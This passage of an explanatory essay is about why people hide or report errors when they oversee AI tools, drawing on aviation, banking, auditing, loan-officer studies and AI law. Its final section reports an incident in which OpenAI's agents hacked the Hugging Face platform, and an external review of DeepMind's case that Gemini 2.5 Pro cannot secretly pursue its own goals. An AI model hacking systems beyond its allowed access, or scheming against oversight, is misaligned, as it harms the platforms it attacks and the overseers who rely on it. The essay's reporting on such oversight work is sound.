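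The usual reply is "just culture", an idea that the psychologist James Reason and the engineer and lawyer David Marx developed around 2000. Marx distinguished three kinds of conduct. Human error is a slip or an honest misjudgement, and the employer should console the person and fix whatever made the slip likely. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut whose danger the person doesn't recognise or thinks is justified, and the employer should coach them. Recklessness is consciously ignoring a serious and unjustifiable risk, and the employer should punish it whether or not the person confesses. Reason suggested asking whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same thing in the same situation.

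A radiologist who reads a scan carefully and agrees with a wrong score has made a human error. A doctor who approves 40 notes in ten minutes because her clinic has scheduled no time to read them is showing at-risk behaviour, and so is her manager. A lawyer who files a brief without looking up a single case, after a court has already sanctioned her for doing so, is reckless. The same act can fall into a different category as people learn more. In early 2023 a lawyer might not have known that ChatGPT invented cases, but by 2026 hardly any lawyer could honestly claim that.

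These categories don't fully answer the objection. In an invented example, overseers have noticed 100 errors. If the employer punishes everyone whose error it discovers, overseers report 15 and outsiders find a tenth of the other 85, so the employer learns of about 24 errors and punishes about 24 people. If it stops punishing those who report, overseers might report 60. Outsiders find four of the remaining 40, so the employer learns of 64 errors but punishes only four people. The employer knows far more, but a careless overseer is much less likely to be punished. Any promise that greatly increases reporting will involve some tradeoff of this kind.

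With AI tools, protecting people from punishment in exchange for honest reports usually looks worthwhile. A tool that misreads one kind of scan may do so in every hospital that uses it, so one honest report can prevent many errors, while punishing one radiologist changes little outside her department. An employer can also discourage carelessness by checking a sample of everyone's work before anything goes wrong. That way, it can discipline people for skipping checks without punishing anyone for admitting what happened as a result.

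The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that who decides whether a mistake was reckless matters more than where the line is drawn. If the manager who bought the AI tool makes that decision, she may blame the user to defend her purchase. Staff will notice this quickly, and no written policy will persuade them to report their mistakes. Courts tend to treat candid lawyers more leniently, but this has a similar weakness, because a lawyer can't predict how a particular judge will see her explanation.

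### Making people report

Lawmakers can also require people to report, but the American record suggests that a requirement alone achieves little. Hospitals must report certain kinds of harm to Medicare's administrators and to states, but HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they seldom reported even the events they had recorded themselves. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* lists a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43 percent of falls in which Medicare residents suffered a major injury and were hospitalized. These reports affect a nursing home's public rating, so the home also has a reputation to protect.

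Since 2015, European aviation law has required pilots, controllers and engineers to report specified safety events within 72 hours of learning about them. Their employers may not punish them for conduct that fits their training and experience, but the law does not protect gross negligence or wilful violations. A duty to report can also make reporting easier socially. A nurse who volunteers a report may seem to be confessing, or accusing a colleague if one was involved, but if she is required to report, she is doing her job.

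#### Britain's duty of candour

The British government wants to give public officials a similar duty to tell the truth, backed by criminal penalties. Its Public Office (Accountability) Bill is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 crush at a football stadium in Sheffield that killed 97 Liverpool fans. An independent panel found in 2012 that the police had covered up their own mistakes and blamed the supporters (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). MPs approved the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, but it has not become law. UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page showed it still in the House of Lords on 26 November. The next vote is on 7 December, according to ExecProsec's *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*, a petition to extend the bill to MPs and peers.

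Under the bill, officials would have to tell an inquiry or inquest that they had relevant information, even if nobody had asked for it. Once the person leading the inquiry directed them to help, they would also have to correct errors in what they had already provided. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) add that they must act "without favour to their own, or another person's position". Anyone who failed to comply in order to impede the inquiry could go to prison for up to two years, and for some of the duties recklessness would be enough. The bill could also apply to private contractors. The notes give the example of a company that supplies a public authority with defective software, as in the Post Office Horizon scandal.

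These rules could help investigators establish what happened when an AI error has done serious harm. They would help less in ordinary cases, because the duty depends on an inquiry or investigation, and a council officer who finds a mistake in last month's AI summary isn't facing one. The duty also would not have covered Craig Guildford's evidence about the invented football match, because it does not extend to parliamentary committees. Vaz says in *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)* that the government plans to extend the duty to investigations of police misconduct and serious healthcare incidents. A separate offence of misleading the public would apply without an inquiry, but only to officials who did so intentionally or recklessly and who knew, or should have known, that their conduct was seriously improper.

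The threat of prison may also give a chief constable some reason not to ask which search tool his staff used, because someone who never asked is harder to convict than someone who asked and lied.

#### Rules for AI developers

American states have begun to require the companies that build the most advanced AI models to report safety incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois will also require independent audits.

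California's act also protects employees from retaliation if they report that their company's work poses a catastrophic danger, broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company and keep them informed about its response. New York's act has no equivalent section, so employees there rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

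These laws do little for a radiologist who trusted a wrong score. She doesn't work for the developer, and one missed bleed is far below the threshold. Whistleblower laws are also written for people who report somebody else's conduct. They stop an employer from punishing her for speaking, but not from disciplining her for the mistake she describes. An engineer at an AI company who discovers that she approved a faulty safety test has the same problem, even though the act covers her employer. She can safely report that the company released a dangerous model, but the act doesn't protect her from the consequences of approving the test.

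## Separating the checker from the user

People risk less by admitting a mistake if they have been promised they won't be punished. Another approach is to assign the checking to someone who has no mistake to admit. If an engineer approved a faulty safety test, a colleague who had no part in the approval can report the fault without exposing a mistake of her own.

### Why a separate checker should report more

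The argument has four steps:

1. Disclosing an AI error is costly mainly because it shows that the person disclosing it relied on a wrong output.
2. A checker who did not choose the tool, use the output or approve it has no reliance to admit.
3. Disclosure therefore costs her little, and may show that she is good at her job.
4. People disclose more of what they know when doing so costs them less.

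If all of this is right, a separate checker will have a higher reporting rate than a user who checks her own work.

A separate checker can help even when users sincerely believe that a wrong output is right, a case where promising them protection doesn't help. A checker who never relied on the output has no reason to persuade herself that it is right.

But a checker can have other reasons to keep quiet about errors. She may share an office with the user, answer to the manager who bought the tool, or hope the same client will hire her again. An employer who wants her to report them freely has to consider everything she could lose by doing so, not just whether she used the output.

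A separate checker may also find fewer errors than the user would. In the earlier example of a misleading error log, users detected 30 of 50 wrong outputs and reported 12. A separate checker who reports 90 percent of the errors she detects must detect at least 14 to report more than the users did. If she knows the work too poorly to detect more than 10, the employer will learn of at most nine errors and would have done better to leave the checking to the users. The Greek teachers, who had no earlier reliance to defend, still let many wrong marks stand.

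### Traders, auditors and bank models

Businesses have long divided work so that nobody can both make a mistake and hide it, a practice accountants call segregation of duties. At a bank, a trader buys and sells, and someone in a separate settlement office confirms each trade with the other side, pays for it and records it. If the trader reports buying 100 contracts and the exchange has a record of 200, the settlement clerk will see the difference because she has a record that the trader did not write.

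The London bank Barings collapsed in February 1995 after letting Nick Leeson run both its futures trading in Singapore and the office that settled the trades. From 1992 he hid losses in error account 88888, which he kept out of most of the reports sent to London. He said he first used it to cover a £20,000 mistake by an inexperienced colleague. According to the official British inquiry, the hidden losses grew from about £2 million at the end of 1992 to £23 million a year later, £208 million by the end of 1994 and £827 million when the bank failed. Its internal auditors had warned in the summer of 1994 that Leeson could make trades and then have them recorded as he wished. They recommended that he give up the settlement work, but he was still in charge of it when Barings collapsed.

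Leeson forged documents and gambled with the bank's money, which very few people who hide an AI error would do. But a settlement manager who did not report to him would have had no reason to keep his secret, and might have exposed it while the losses were still small.

Auditors have a stricter version of the same rule. Their international code of ethics describes a "self-review threat", the danger that an accountant will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement made by herself or by someone else in her firm. A colleague at the same firm is therefore not independent, because the firm's reputation is at stake too. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars audit firms from keeping the books of the listed companies they audit. It also requires lead audit partners to hand over each client after five years.

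American bank regulators applied the idea to statistical models, such as those that predict which borrowers will default. Under the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, the staff who validated a model generally had not developed it, did not use it and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers and users could do some of the work, but an independent party had to review it critically and carry out further checks. The regulators wrote that challenging a model effectively takes incentives, competence and influence. Separating the checker from the user provides only the incentives. An independent checker may still be a junior employee whose objections everyone ignores. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control.

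In April 2026 the regulators replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still says that reviewers should be independent enough to be objective, and that banks should watch for conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models. But its section on validation no longer says that staff should have no stake in the result. Instead, the regulators wrote that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk management. Supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for departing from the guidance.

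The change has some merit, because a rigorous review by an interested party can be better than a careless one by a stranger. But an outsider can see who reports to whom much more easily than she can judge rigour, and an interested reviewer may sincerely believe she has been rigorous when she has not.

The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators consider too novel and fast-changing. A bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications must therefore decide for itself who should check the summaries. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, plans to ask banks how they use such systems, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). Many banks had relied heavily on the old rules, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), so they may keep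 their separate validation teams in the meantime.

### Loan officers who expected a successor

The best evidence that people report bad news more honestly when someone else will soon look at their work comes from a bank in Argentina. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008; final version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2010) studied 100 loan officers who dealt with 1,248 small and medium-sized firms.

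Each officer recommended how much the bank should lend to a firm and then rated, every month, how likely the firm was to repay. A bad rating therefore reflected on her earlier advice, much as an AI error reflects on the person who relied on it. For firms that were not in default, she could choose any rating from 1, the safest, to 3.

The bank's policy recommended that no officer keep a firm for more than three years. The chance of a handover was below 5 percent a month for the first two and a half years, then rose sharply. An officer who had kept a firm for 34 months had a 58 percent chance of losing it within the next three months. The timing depended on when she took on the firm, not on how the firm was doing. This makes the study more informative than the 1997 research on Californian banks, where bad loans may have caused managers to leave.

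A firm's health can change over three years, so the researchers compared each officer's rating with those that other banks gave the same firm in the same month. After allowing for the other banks' ratings, firms that an officer rated 2 at the end of her first year were about 20 percentage points more likely to default within 12 months than firms she rated 1. At the end of the second year there was no difference, so her ratings no longer helped the bank tell good borrowers from bad. By the end of the third year, when a handover was likely, the difference was 28 percentage points.

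The officers had been giving weak firms ratings that were too favourable, and they corrected these ratings as the handover approached. Officers who ended up keeping their firms did the same, so the prospect of a successor was enough to prompt the corrections. The bank's separate computer ratings, calculated from firms' accounts and repayment records, showed no such pattern. This suggests that the officers had been gathering information all along and leaving some of it out of their own ratings.

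#### Why a successor made them honest

The researchers had no data on officers' pay, so they used the number of firms an officer managed as a sign of how much the bank trusted her. Officers who downgraded a firm in their third year with it went on to manage about 15 percent fewer firms. If a successor exposed the problem instead, the drop was two to five times as large, depending on the estimate. A new officer who downgraded a firm in her first six months saw no drop, since nobody blamed her for the loan.

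These figures give a rough idea of how likely exposure has to be before honesty pays. Suppose that reporting a problem costs an officer 1 and that having a successor expose it costs *k*. If the chance of exposure is *c*, reporting is the better choice when:

*c* × *k* ≥ 1

If exposure harms a career twice as much as reporting does, the chance of exposure has to be at least 50 percent for reporting to be the better choice. If it does five times as much harm, 20 percent is enough. In the invented example of an overseer's reputation, the chance had to be 58 percent when she faced no extra penalty for hiding an error, so these real careers were more favourable to honesty. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a struggling firm will recover before anyone looks at it, which is a reason to wait. An overseer has less to gain by waiting, because a false figure in a client's report won't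 correct itself.

The researchers expected older officers to behave differently, because one bad loan does less to change the bank's opinion of someone with a long record. The oldest quarter of officers did not change their ratings as a handover approached, and neither admissions nor exposure noticeably hurt their careers. Ratings were also more biased where the officer had arranged more of the lending. Both results suggest that officers were protecting their reputations, although the bank may have given older officers different kinds of firms.

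More honest ratings also helped the bank's good customers. The bank lent more overall as the ratings became more informative, and total bank borrowing by the firms in the study rose by about 11 percent in the year before a likely handover.

The study covered one bank in one country. Successors rarely had to downgrade a firm, because the previous officer had usually done so already, so the estimate of how much exposure hurts an officer rests on few cases. The study also did not test permanent separation, because every officer continued to judge her own loans. It does show that people who expect an independent check become more honest beforehand. A separate checker may therefore do as much good by prompting users to report errors as by finding errors herself.

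#### Rotation without records

Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) found in *Costs of Job Rotation* that rotating loan officers between branches made lending worse at a state-owned bank in India. They studied one-year loans to farmers, who kept no accounts and paid no tax. The bank moved officers to a new branch after about three years, so a loan made late in an officer's term came due under a successor. Compared with earlier loans, those made in the last six months of an expected term were 10 percent more likely to default, and those made in the last month 22 percent more likely.

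The researchers think this happened because officers chose borrowers based on personal impressions, which no successor could verify. If a loan failed, the bank could not tell whether the first officer had chosen badly or the second had failed to collect the money, so neither had much reason to try hard. However, as their terms ended, officers lent less often to farmers who had defaulted before, and those defaults were in the bank's records.

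An independent checker of AI oversight therefore needs evidence. A year later, she can still compare an invented figure with the original filing. But if a doctor accepted an AI system's advice partly because the patient seemed well, and wrote down neither the advice nor her impression, a successor will not be able to tell whether the doctor made a mistake.

### What separation cannot fix

Many AI errors come to light only when someone uses the output. A checker may notice nothing odd in a treatment plan, and the doctor may learn it was wrong only when the patient fails to improve. Suppose an AI system makes 50 errors, and a separate checker finds and reports 30 of them before anyone acts on them. Users rely on the other 20, later discover 10, and report four. The employer now knows about 34 errors instead of 12, but the six that users are hiding have all reached a patient or a client. The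 employer still needs to make it safe for users to report these errors, or find a way to hear about them from someone else. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who orders changes to an AI system based on patients' reports, which don't have to go through the doctor who relied on the system.

#### Checkers who approve what they check

A checker who approves an output becomes partly responsible for it. After the errors in his order, Judge Wingate began requiring a second law clerk to review each draft. This should catch more false citations before they reach the docket. But if one gets through, both clerks will have a reason to keep quiet about it.

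The Argentine bank's experience suggests that a checker's independence also declines over time. New loan officers could criticise a loan freely for about six months, but after that a downgrade began to hurt their own careers. Someone who has checked the same AI tool for two years has approved thousands of its outputs, and a fault she discovers now may have been in many of them.

An employer can reduce concealment by having someone other than the overseer audit a sample of finished work. The auditor doesn't approve any of the work, so an error she finds doesn't implicate her unless she missed the same fault in an earlier sample. Replacing her every year or two would make that less likely.

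#### Two people who rely on each other

A second checker adds less than people might expect if each of them relaxes because the other is there. If each detects a share *d* of errors, and they miss errors independently of each other, together they detect:

1 − (1 − *d*)²

Two people who each detect 80 percent of errors will together detect 96 percent. If each becomes less careful and detects only 60 percent, they will together detect 84 percent, barely more than one careful person working alone. If each detects less than about 55 percent, they will together detect fewer errors than that one person.

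The formula also assumes that the two checkers miss different errors, which is often untrue. Suppose that 15 of every 100 errors are too subtle for either checker to see, and that each finds 80 of the other 85. Even if both work as hard as ever, together they will find only about 85, so the second checker catches about five more errors instead of 16. Two people with the same training who have read the same persuasive AI explanation may do no better.

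Hospitals often require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. Koyama and colleagues reviewed the research in 2020 and found too little evidence to say whether this led to fewer errors than a check by one nurse. The second nurse often already knows the first one's answer, and agreeing with it is easier than working it out again. An employer who pays for two checks should record who missed what and keep each person from seeing the other's result. The Indian bank could not do this for its farm loans, and the defaults suggest that both officers took less care.

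#### Expertise, cooperation and cost

The user of an output is often the person who understands it best. She knows the patient or the client, and an outsider may take an hour to learn what she already knows. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest this as one reason the Argentine bank did not move its officers more often. They also suggest that a borrower might not cooperate with an officer whose only job was to find bad news. Similarly, doctors might stop discussing their doubts with a checker if any conversation could lead to a report.

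Independent checking also becomes more expensive as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as an AI system becomes more reliable. A company may therefore go without human checks and accept occasional failures, delay adopting the better system, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert.

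Suppose, for example, that an employer cannot see whether a checker has read an output properly, only whether the output later causes trouble. The employer pays her a bonus for each output that causes none. Reading an output properly reveals every error but takes effort that she values at $1. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, reading raises her chance of the bonus from 90 to 100 percent, so the bonus must be at least $10 to make reading worthwhile. If the AI is wrong only 1 percent of the time, reading raises her chance from 99 to 100 percent, so the bonus must be at least $100. The employer would have to pay it for almost every output, including the 99 percent that the AI got right.

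Paying for each error she catches would be cheaper, but she might then report things that aren't errors. Bastani and Cachon's work suggests another way to save money. If people know which tasks an AI system tends to get wrong, they can concentrate their checking on those. For example, a hospital might have a second doctor review every scan of a kind that its AI tool often misreads, but only a few of the others.

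### When one person has to do both jobs

A doctor who practises alone has no colleague to hand the checking to. Small organisations can still get some of the benefits of separation by making it likely that somebody else will see an error.

Automatic logs are the easiest way to start. If the software saves each AI draft along with the version the doctor signed, it records corrections that the doctor never reported. Someone at the software company or a local hospital could then count how often doctors changed a dose, without anyone having to admit anything. Most changes will be stylistic, but an AI system can pass on the ones that matter. The user must not be able to edit or delete the log, or they could falsify it as Leeson did his reports to London. Logs also can't reveal an error that the doctor noticed after signing and left in place.

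Random re-checks can find those errors. Another person or an AI system re-checks a sample of finished work, and the user doesn't know in advance which cases will be chosen. If being exposed harms users two to five times as much as reporting an error themselves, as at the Argentine bank, the chance of exposure has to reach 20 to 50 percent for reporting to be the better choice. A re-checker who finds 80 percent of errors would therefore have to look at 25 to 63 percent of the work. That is too much for most employers to have people re-check, but they could re-check outputs that might cause serious harm more often than the rest.

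An AI re-checker could review everything, and it has no career to protect. But if it is the same model that produced the output, or a closely related one, it may make the same mistakes. Its findings also have to go to someone other than the user, who could otherwise hide them along with the original error.

Employers can also plant errors to measure how many are caught and reported. Airport security services have done this for decades, with software that inserts pictures of guns and bombs into X-ray images of real bags. A hospital could put 20 false statements into draft notes and withdraw any that the doctors missed before anybody acted on them. If the doctors corrected 14 and reported seven of those, they caught 70 percent of the errors and reported half of the ones they caught. Employers cannot calculate either rate from ordinary error logs.

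Planted errors would also reduce the bonus needed to keep checkers vigilant. If the AI in the bonus example is wrong 1 percent of the time and the employer adds errors to another 4 percent of outputs, careful reading matters in 5 percent of cases. The bonus can then drop from $100 to $20, provided the employer withholds it when a checker misses a planted error.

However, planted errors can't reproduce the situation where people are most tempted to hide an error. A doctor who finds a planted error in a draft has not yet relied on it. To test whether she would admit to relying on a false statement, the hospital would have to let her treat a patient based on one, which would be indefensible.

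Rotation is often possible even where permanent separation is not. For example, two small practices could swap a week's notes each quarter. American bank regulators have long advised banks to make employees in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks away each year, because a fraud that needs daily attention tends to surface when someone else is doing the work. Hertzberg and colleagues point out that random handovers could keep everyone honest and cost less than moving everyone on schedule, since the officers responded to the threat of a successor as well as to an actual one. For AI tools, the handover should include the saved outputs so the successor can check them.

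### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act generally allows the same person to use a high-risk AI system and oversee it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* how the Act divides responsibility for oversight. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

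Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the only psychological bias that the act names. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this duty is partly misplaced, because the bias also depends on people's motivation and on how their organisation works, which providers don't control. Concealment depends on these things too, so an overseer who knows she might trust the system too much can still have good reason to hide that she did.

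The act comes closest to requiring separation in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The act's recitals, which explain its purpose, allow one of the two people to be the system's operator, so the checkers need not both be independent of the user. The check also takes place before anyone relies on the match, so it does little to bring out an error that one of the two discovers afterwards.

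The act's record-keeping rules may do more against concealment. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the log must identify the people who verified each result. An investigator could find out who approved a false match without relying on anyone's memory, though six months is short for errors that take years to appear.

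In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these oversight rules. For systems in listed areas such as hiring, education and credit, the start date would move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, including a hospital's scanning tool, it would move from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and the member states both backed the later dates in 2026.

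American federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their inventory for 2025. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system they use in official decisions, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. Agencies would then have a reason to look for their own errors, because an audit would make judges more likely to uphold their decisions.

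### AI developers who judge their own systems

Companies that build advanced AI models usually decide for themselves whether those models are safe to release. Their staff design the tests, run them and write up the results, often while the company is competing to launch. This is self-review by the auditors' standard, even if one team builds the model and another tests it, because both teams work for the same company.

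Some outsiders have begun to review this work, with very different kinds of access. In August 2026, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the report's opening, reprinted by beSpacific (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. OpenAI could redact the report, but the reviewers stated that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Greenblatt (2026) noted in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the reviewers concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope.

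The reviewers of a safety case published by Google DeepMind had more time but saw much less. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people each spent about a day a week for three months examining the argument. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had the chance to comment on a draft near the end.

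Otherwise they worked from published documents. They did not see the engineering records that would normally support a safety case, such as lists of hazards and estimates of risk, and did not know whether these existed. They could not tell which staff would use the model, whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees, or whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so they had to choose a definition.

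OpenAI let its reviewers investigate from inside the company, but it set the dates and controlled what information left the company. The reviewers of the safety case could examine any part of the argument and publish without permission, but they had to rely on what DeepMind had made public. Reviewers who need an invitation also have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, as does a checker who hopes for another contract. There is no sign that this influenced METR's investigation, but a legal right of access would remove the concern.

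METR wants AI companies to log incidents of this kind systematically. According to The Decoder, METR would ideally have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. A log would matter as much as the investigators, because outsiders can't ask to review an incident they have never heard of.

A law signed in July 2026 will make Illinois the first American state to require outside review. From 2028, large developers of the most advanced models will need an independent audit every year. How much auditors reveal will depend on whether they can see internal records and choose what to examine, and on whether a developer can replace them if it dislikes their findings.
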